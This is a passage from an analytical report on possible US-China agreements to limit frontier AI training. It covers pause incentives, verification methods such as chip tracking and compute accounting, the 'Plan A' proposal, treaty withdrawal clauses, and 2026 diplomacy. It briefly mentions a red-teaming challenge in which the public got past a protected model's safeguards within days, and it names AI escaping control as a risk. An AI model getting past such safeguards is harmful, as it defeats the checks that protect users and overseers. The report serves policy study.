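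An AI company on pause should find it easier to stay ready than a weapons laboratory did, because its chips can serve customers and its researchers can work on safety. But a rival could also keep working on new algorithms during a pause, much as Soviet designers worked on warheads.

The test halts also give China a reason to wait. Governments found it easiest to stop when they had just got what they wanted from testing. A Chinese developer that is months behind has not reached that point, so Beijing might prefer to pause after its companies have caught up. That would be good for safety, since nobody would be racing any longer, but Washington would have to accept losing its lead.

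American CFC producers came to want a treaty partly because their own government had restricted them first. AI companies under a domestic cap might likewise press for limits on their Chinese competitors. They might also press for repeal, especially if the cap is expensive. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a company that stops improving its best model has no obvious replacement to sell.

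These precedents favour small and specific steps. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up part of the American lead, and Washington could end it if China did not respond. A cap that delayed progress by a year would be much more like the moratorium of 1958, with a rival close enough to overtake. A government that wants such a cap should have reasons that do not depend on China, such as preventing accidents at its own companies. If it also hopes China will respond in kind, it could copy Kennedy's pledge of 1963 by naming one activity that outsiders can observe, asking China privately beforehand, and promising to stop that activity only for as long as China does.

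## Whether compliance with AI limits can be checked

Outsiders could check Kennedy's pledge from a distance, but a training run happens inside a building, and even an inspector standing next to the computers learns almost nothing about what they are computing.

To check a limit on AI, inspectors need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and what researchers are working on. Where the chips are is easiest to check, because chips are expensive and only a handful of factories make them. Their use is harder to check, because the same chip can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and the evidence is in code and data that companies keep secret.

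Research is the hardest to check. A better algorithm can start as an idea in one person's head, and the experiments that test it may need only a few chips among thousands doing ordinary work. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore depend mostly on informers, interviews and spies.

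### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can train a model together over a network.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology.

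Chips could also report their location. A chip exchanges messages with servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place, so this works only if the chip resists tampering.

Nvidia is introducing location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China but not to identify the building an inspector would need to visit.

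Satellite images can help check large sites, though they cannot show how many chips are inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with company announcements and finds discrepancies.

Chip smuggling suggests how hard a first count would be. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer that handled $4.6 billion worth. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. An agreement would therefore have to cover data centres in third countries too.

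### Checking what the chips do

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors have to confirm both that an operator has described its declared work accurately and that its chips are doing nothing else. They propose six layers of verification. Each layer, in its full form, could make both checks alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it works | What could defeat it | How ready it is |
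|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Back doors from the manufacturer, tampering by the owner | Some features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Tampering, or traffic disguised as permitted work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
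| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work, and sensors show whether it accounts for all the chips' activity | Code and data designed to pass the rerun, or work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal group of cheats | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People who lie well | Could start soon |
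| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Good secrecy; other countries may also doubt the findings | Already in use |

The sensor layer depends on a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting:

1. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips do.
2. Inspectors pick some jobs and rerun parts of them in a secure facility that both sides trust.
3. If the results match, they add up the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed.
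4. They compare this with the chip-hours the whole data centre could have supplied. If little is left over, there was no room for a large forbidden run.

The rerun is the difficult step. It needs a building where neither government can steal the other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same job can also give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheat could exploit.

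Scher and Thiergart see promise in a simpler method that limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The group can run a model that answers users' questions, but it cannot exchange data fast enough to train a model efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but none of the code. The method suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months.

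Another proposal is to place a secure processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, next to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure around the hardware might destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it.

An agreement such as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which restricts only dangerous models, also needs reliable tests of whether a model is dangerous. One state could test another's model in a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both have approved and keeps both the model and the test secret. Some Nvidia chips already offer a version of this, but it may not stop a government's best hackers. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

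### How soon could this be ready?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that physical inspections could start immediately, and that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They thought most other methods needed years of research. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until research has advanced a lot.

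The two years that Scher and Thiergart allowed for FlexHEG have passed, and engineers are still testing prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot system that uses network taps to rerun work from one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so Lucid's project is more useful than Amodo's for judging whether these methods would stop a determined cheat.

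*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a short fingerprint, or hash, of all the data passing through them, without revealing its contents. An auditor could later demand the original data for analysis in a secure facility. If the operator supplied different data, its fingerprint would not match the recorded one.

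The field of AI verification is growing but remains small. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI goals could be turned into claims that inspectors can check. It describes some of the methods as more mature than others.

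Good tools for checking data centres would still leave some AI unmonitored. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement on frontier training could exclude such devices, as the test ban excluded underground tests.

### Plan A's monitored data centres

Plan A tries to make an agreement work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps:

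1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check where the chips go.
2. The two governments find the existing chips. The largest data centres are too big to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to the rest.
3. Nearly all the chips go into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side can audit the other's work.

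The team estimates that this would account for at least 98.5% of existing chips, which looks optimistic for a first count in China today. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s by the end of 2025, so a count that accurate would miss at most about 30,000. Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smugglers also falsify the sales records that Plan A would use.

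Plan A's inspectors would have China's permission to look, which today's investigators lack, and most of the chips they had to find would be newer. Plan A projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by early 2029, roughly nine times as many as at the end of 2025. If governments soon start tracking new chips from the factory, the older smuggled ones will become a small part of the total, but if they wait for a treaty, they will have several more years of sales to reconstruct.

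### What could 1.5% of the chips do?

Suppose a state has a million H100-class chips and hides 1.5% of them. It then has 15,000 hidden chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that is a realistic average in training. Together they deliver

15,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of an old model, at MIRI's limit | 10^23 | Under five hours |
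| New model, at MIRI's ceiling | 10^24 | About two days |
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | About 39 days |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | About 2.6 years |
| New model, at the looser ceiling | 10^27 | About 5.3 years |

In a year, the hidden chips could do about 190 times as much computing as MIRI's draft allows for one model, which would defeat that limit. They would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, because they could do only a fifth of the computing it allows.

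Exceeding MIRI's ceiling would not immediately give a violator a dangerous model, because the draft lets people keep using existing models that took far more compute. Training a new model from scratch to surpass them would take much longer than two days. The limit on further training is more vulnerable, because a government that already has a strong model could exceed it in an afternoon and keep improving the model in secret.

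A longer project is also more likely to be discovered. Suppose, as an illustration, that whistleblowers and spies have a 5% chance each month of exposing it. They would have about a 0.3% chance of catching a two-day run, but a 96% chance of catching one that lasted 5.3 years. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors needed a 45% chance of catching a cheat in time. Whistleblowers and spies would need about a year to reach that. They would have longer if the project had to set up a hidden site first, but 15,000 chips would draw only about 20 megawatts, which a large factory can also use.

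Better algorithms shorten these times. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a cheat who wants the equivalent of today's 10^27 run would finish soonest by waiting about 19 months and then training for 11. The project would take two and a half years, including the wait, instead of more than five, and the chance of discovery would fall to about 79%.

The 98.5% figure also covers only where the chips are, so inspectors could locate every chip and still miss a forbidden run. If compute accounting in the declared data centres missed 1% of the work, that would equal nearly 10,000 more hidden chips.

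A looser ceiling is easier to enforce but lets companies openly build more powerful models. Governments that want MIRI's ceiling need either much better detection or a way to make a small covert project unattractive.

### Would a covert project stay weak?

One critic doubted Plan A's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive. The critic argued that an open race would finish the same work in about a year, and that the secret project could read all the research companies had to publish.

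The designers replied that chips largely determine the speed of progress. In their scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million that would otherwise be doing AI research. They also want companies to improve their models mainly with more chips, so there are fewer new algorithms to copy. They expect better lie detectors and monitoring to expose a hidden project before it succeeds.

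The comparison of chips is a good reason to expect a slow project. If speed depended on chips alone, one year's work would take 200 years, so the estimate of about ten years already allows for large gains from better methods. But nobody knows how large those gains would be, and the team admits substantial uncertainty. If a discovery cut the computing needed for training to a hundredth, the project could finish much sooner than estimated.

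### Does checking require a surveillance state?

Some critics of Plan A fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of everyone who owns a computer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, much as existing rules for addictive medicines apply to manufacturers and pharmacies. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so an ordinary laptop does not contain one. Training a frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could assemble that many in secret.

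The essay acknowledges some drawbacks. Regulation of the chip industry would become much stricter, and companies could no longer train new models for public download. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments might tax the devices or make manufacturers redesign the chips.

This is a convincing answer, but, as Astral Codex Ten accepts, only while training a dangerous model takes more computers than a university has.

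The objection is also stronger against limits on research. Inspectors can count chips without knowing much about the people who use them. To find out whether a scientist is working on a forbidden algorithm, a government may have to question the scientist, read messages or reward colleagues for informing. Baker and colleagues warn that people could abuse lie detectors and that verification can concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring tool for enforcement.

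### How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that people working on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms control inspectors check whether a rival's weapons stay within agreed limits. Counting chips is technically closer to the IAEA's work, but politically a deal between the United States and China would be arms control.

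The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means eight kilograms, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon.

A similar standard for AI would be the number of chips that could break the limit in a month. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is roughly 1,000 H100s, and for 10^27 it is nearly a million. Inspectors would have to keep tightening this standard, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which changes little.

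IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that governments declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned how much Iraq had hidden. Countries that accept the later Additional Protocol let inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust, which can contain traces of secret nuclear work. Dust samples would not reveal a secret AI training run, because it leaves no such traces.

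The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to AI in one way, because its inspectors visit private companies that make useful products. Governments declare factories whose chemicals could also go into weapons, and inspectors visit some of them each year. They check equipment and records for up to four days at plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals, and usually for one day at the others. The instrument that analyses samples can work in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so the company's other ingredients stay secret.

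A member can also demand an inspection of any site it suspects. The host may cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computer screens, as long as it addresses the suspicion some other way. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stockpile it had declared, and continued to use chemical weapons.

Network taps could protect secrets as the blinded instrument does, by showing inspectors only whether the work matched the declaration. But nobody has a list of dangerous computations like the list of substances that chemists look for. AI secrets are also easier to steal than a chemical plant's, because a thief can copy a model as a file. AI companies would therefore have good reason to demand stronger protection than chemical companies get.

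Panda argues that politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has, and recommends doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. American and Chinese engineers could similarly compare methods for checking AI limits, using a small group of chips that held no secrets.

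### What can begin before the tools are ready?

| Step | How to check it | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and waiting periods at home | The government's legal powers over its own companies | Now |
| Declaring data centres and giving notice of large training runs | Satellites, sales records and spies, with gaps | Now |
| Following new chips from the factory | Inspectors at a few factories, later location checks | Now, if the countries with the factories agree |
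| Stopping training by shutting down data centres | Inspectors, satellites and power use | Now, at enormous cost |
| Limiting training while data centres keep running | Taps, sensors and reruns | In a year or two at the earliest |
| Banning kinds of research | Interviews, informers and spies | Now, but with little confidence |

A total shutdown is easier to check than a moderate limit, because it is much easier for inspectors to tell that a building has no power than to tell which program its computers are running. David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that new verification tools would let them start again. An agreement with better verification would therefore do much less economic damage to both countries, since their companies could keep serving customers.

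An international version of Amodei's waiting period would need some of the most advanced verification tools, because inspectors would have to confirm which model a company was using for its own research. This is one of the claims Amodo hopes to make checkable. Inside the United States, auditors could start with access to the company's records and the right to question its staff.

Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods would work for domestic regulation. If American auditors tried meters and reruns in the checks the California bill would require, engineers could find the faults in these methods before two rival governments had to rely on the results.

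## What happens when a party cheats or leaves

Even a good inspector can only report a breach. The other side must then decide how to respond, and its options may be worse than before it signed. Several years into an agreement, both countries may own far more chips, and the country that was behind may have caught up. If the agreement collapses then, the race that follows could be faster and closer than the one it interrupted. Judging a staged plan therefore requires considering how each stage might fail. The two governments lose little if an exchange of information breaks down, but the collapse of a limit on training could leave the world worse off than if they had never agreed.

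### When should the limits end?

A treaty can end because it has achieved its aim or because a member wants to leave early. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of START and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone agreements. Some expire on a fixed date and all let members withdraw, but none sets a goal that would end the treaty once achieved.

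An AI agreement probably needs such a clause more than those treaties did, because its members would give up large benefits for as long as the limits lasted. Finke calls a condition that loosens the limits once it is met a "relaxation condition". If the limit is a ceiling on training compute, meeting the condition would raise the ceiling, probably in several steps.

Finke grades the possible conditions partly on accuracy, meaning how well they track the real danger even when companies try to game them, and on how easily members could verify that someone had met them:

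| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the date |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | Other members may dispute the reason |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limits in place |
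| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how to measure it |
| Conditions that members choose later | Not graded | Not graded | Members may never agree on them |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the ceiling, but a government could easily be fooled about it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the condition had been the first result, governments would have raised the ceiling too early.

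Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later:

1. The limits apply from the start and last for five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes relaxation conditions. They have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
3. If the members accept the conditions, they raise the ceiling when someone meets them.
4. If they can't agree within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
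5. A member can leave after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

Finke models the plan on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later in Montreal. The plan reverses that order, setting limits first and then using research to decide how to loosen them.

If members deadlock over whether to keep the limits, MIRI's draft treaty leaves them in force. In Finke's design, the limits end unless members agree to an extension, so a government that wants them to end can refuse. This makes Finke's agreement easier to sign, but companies that expected it to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing for larger training runs. Finke sees this weakness in any fixed end date.

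### Why four months' notice?

Finke bases the notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. A country outside the agreement, until then far behind, might buy enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and start building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to train by the time it opened. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave the members waiting while the outsider trained.

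Four months is a fairly short notice period. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, roughly 70% had longer ones. Other draft AI treaties also allow more time, with six months in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and 12 in MIRI's draft.

The calculation works less well when the country leaving is the United States or China, because its data centres already exist. A great power with about a million H100 chips could exceed even the looser ceiling of 10^27 FLOP about a month after its notice period ended. Its rival would be free to respond at the same time only if it had also given notice promptly.

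A shorter notice period for withdrawal protects members better from outsiders but less well from each other. Scher and colleagues put more weight on the danger from other members. Under MIRI's draft, a country that leaves must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during the 12-month notice period. Rebuilding would then take years. But a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice.

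Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. If a treaty has no such clause, the general law of treaties usually prevents a member from leaving unless all the others consent. The law makes an exception for fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up might qualify. So a government could find a legal argument for leaving even without a withdrawal clause.

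### Three treaties that members left

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the longest notice period of the three. Any member could terminate it at the end of 1936 with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the British or American one, gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed for every member two years later.

The two years gave the naval powers time to negotiate, but Japan walked out of the talks in London in January 1936. Britain and Japan both began building new battleships in 1937. Japan had been designing ships far larger than the treaty allowed while the limits still applied. Since a battleship took about four years to build, Britain and the United States had time to respond. The treaty had lasted almost 15 years, and Finke counts it as a relative success.

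North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty went worse. Members can leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, but suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The notice period allowed time for talks with the United States, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

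That agreement collapsed in 2002. After expelling the inspectors, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty after all, and claimed that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which have not made it give up its nuclear weapons. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal, and no other country has left the treaty.

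In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty, saying that it stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal. During the notice period the two governments signed a new treaty limiting nuclear warheads. When the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement on multiple-warhead missiles that had never taken effect.

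The notice clauses in these treaties gave other countries a warning and some time to negotiate. Only one government, in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and its reversal lasted about ten years. None of the clauses stopped a government that was determined to leave.

The other members had time to react mainly because the forbidden weapons took so long to build. The first American interceptor missiles were in place in 2004, more than two years after Bush gave notice, and there were too few of them to stop a Russian attack. A country leaving an AI agreement might only need to run a new program on chips it was already using.

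### The "dry tinder" objection

The chips a country has when it leaves also matter, and Plan A would let both countries build a great many. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

Plan A holds back new algorithms from about 2030 but lets the world's compute grow. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If so, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

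Unused algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use every published method the governments had forbidden. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try them, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that more chips can't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week for the result however many chips they own. This makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but the paper's objection to Plan A holds even if the speedup is much smaller. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that researchers need four times as much compute to work twice as fast. On that assumption, the extra compute of 2040 would still shorten a year's work to about four days, and the extra compute of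 2033 to about five weeks.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be more dangerous. But if the risk were 10%, partly because a shortage of chips kept progress slow, then a deal that greatly expanded the world's supply of chips and later failed could raise the risk substantially.

Forethought suggests doing the reverse of Plan A at first, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to scrap chips that companies had already bought. The drawback is that algorithms leak, so a covert project could copy a better algorithm, though it couldn't copy a data centre. Forethought also thinks, like Kokotajlo, that a larger model of a familiar kind is probably safer than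 a new design. It leans towards starting with algorithms but isn't sure.

MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem. It bans the research that would produce a stock of forbidden algorithms, but it lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with such chips might break out quickly, while a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more. They allowed the chips so that people could keep using existing AI.

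### Making chips easy to disable

Members of the AI Futures Project think that the collapse of a deal is a bigger danger than a covert project. One of them estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Another estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake Plan A or come close enough to force the others to race, and thinks this would be only slightly worse than a breakdown. These are guesses, but a high chance of collapse fits the record of arms control better than a low one.

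The project would make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would wreck its own equipment as it left so that the other couldn't seize it. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the other side to keep working. Each country would keep a smaller reserve at home, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. In theory, a breakdown would then return both countries to where they started.

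Forethought doubts that this would work, for three reasons:

- **Detection might take too long.** If an intelligence explosion lasts only days, a country could copy its new models to a safe place before anyone destroyed its data centres.
- **The cheat could prepare.** It might disable the shutdown mechanism in secret or send troops to guard its data centres. The arrangement also gets more complicated if a third power catches up, because nobody has a good answer to where Europe's chips should go.
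- **The other side might not go through with it.** Forethought worries most about this.

If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Both sides would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and this would destroy most of the physical economy. China would also end up further behind, because in Plan A's figures for 2040 the United States has less than twice as much compute as China but a reserve ten times as large. China might therefore reasonably prefer to keep its chips and race.

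The same numbers make an American threat to destroy Chinese data centres more believable, since the destruction would leave the United States with a bigger lead. The arrangement would therefore deter China better than it deterred the United States, and Chinese negotiators would probably notice this imbalance.

Forethought mentions that reliable AI systems could decide when to destroy the data centres, so that no leader could hesitate. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether it was real.

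*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method, but Chinese regulators do not. The president telephones Xi, and they bargain, threaten and shout until Xi gives in. The essay's author doubts that either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. A country might also pull the lever for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its rival depends more on chips.

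Like critics of MAIM, the author adds that AI offers no warning sign as clear as a missile launch. One of Plan A's designers replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute, and invited critics to propose something better. That is a fair argument for preferring the plan to an open race, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how a dispute over one training method could end without wrecking its economy.

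### Can a response come in time?

A response can prevent a breakout only if it works faster than the cheat does. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Response | Time to take effect | Could stop or match a breakout lasting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months to years | Years | The government may accept the cost |
| Suspending one's own duties, such as admitting inspectors | Days | None by itself | Each side sees less of the other |
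| Resuming development | Days if data centres are ready, 4–12 months if not | Several months | It restarts the race |
| Shutting off chips remotely | Minutes to hours, if the locks work | Days | Tampering, false alarms and misuse |
| Sabotage or air strikes | Days to weeks | Weeks | War between nuclear powers |

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

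Under the draft, a government that can't get the Council's approval may still act alone. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, but in an emergency it may sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that Washington or Beijing would keep a promise not to retaliate after a foreign air strike on its own territory.

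Suspension is common in arms control, but it does little to undo a breach and can reduce restraint. It did so in 2023, when Russia suspended its part in New START, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. The United States had gone further in 2019 and left the INF Treaty because Russia had violated it, which also reduced restraint by freeing Russia from the limits.

That leaves resuming development as the most likely response to a Chinese or American breach. Gan models whether that response would come in time. In his example, two countries pause, and the one that is behind restarts in secret. It begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leading country has to discover the breach and restart within those 12 months.

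The time available shrinks during the pause if both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months:

| When the cheating starts | Time to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|
| At the beginning of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. They would have to work faster and faster, at a growing cost. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to the two governments after about 19 months. If inspection were half as expensive, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original cost the agreement could not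 begin.

The leader also has to be willing to restart. In a version of the model where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than add to the danger by racing too. The rival knows this, so the threat to resume doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. People who think a race would almost certainly kill everyone therefore can't rely on the threat of a race to enforce an agreement.

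Gan's dates depend on illustrative numbers and are not forecasts, but the time to respond would shrink under any pause that let both sides keep adding chips. A freeze on the number of chips would prevent this and remove most of Forethought's dry tinder. But it would also remove much of the growth that makes Plan A attractive to both governments, and a party that cheated could still gain time from better algorithms.

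## Whether the conditions for agreement exist between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on a limit on AI training, though they have made some smaller agreements. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The conditions behind the nuclear treaties were shared fear, rough parity, a way to check compliance, support at home, and limits that left both sides secure. The results of the three meetings show how far those conditions hold for AI.

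### What the two governments agreed in 2026

AI was a minor subject at the May summit in Beijing. The White House's account of the summit dealt mainly with trade, while China's foreign minister stressed a broader strategic understanding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, reports that after the summit the two countries agreed to set up government talks on AI.

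The first session took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. This arrangement gives the AI talks senior leaders and a regular forum, but a tariff dispute could easily interrupt them.

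When Xi's visit ended, each government published its own version of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
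| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The differences are small. But the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and China's published text didn't use the term. In November, Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used it only when reporting Trump's words. The name could complicate a later treaty banning "superintelligence", which would need another word for what it banned if one party used that word for every chatbot.

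Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether the exchange planned for that month took place as a separate session. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but Xinhua's account of their meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or any results from one.

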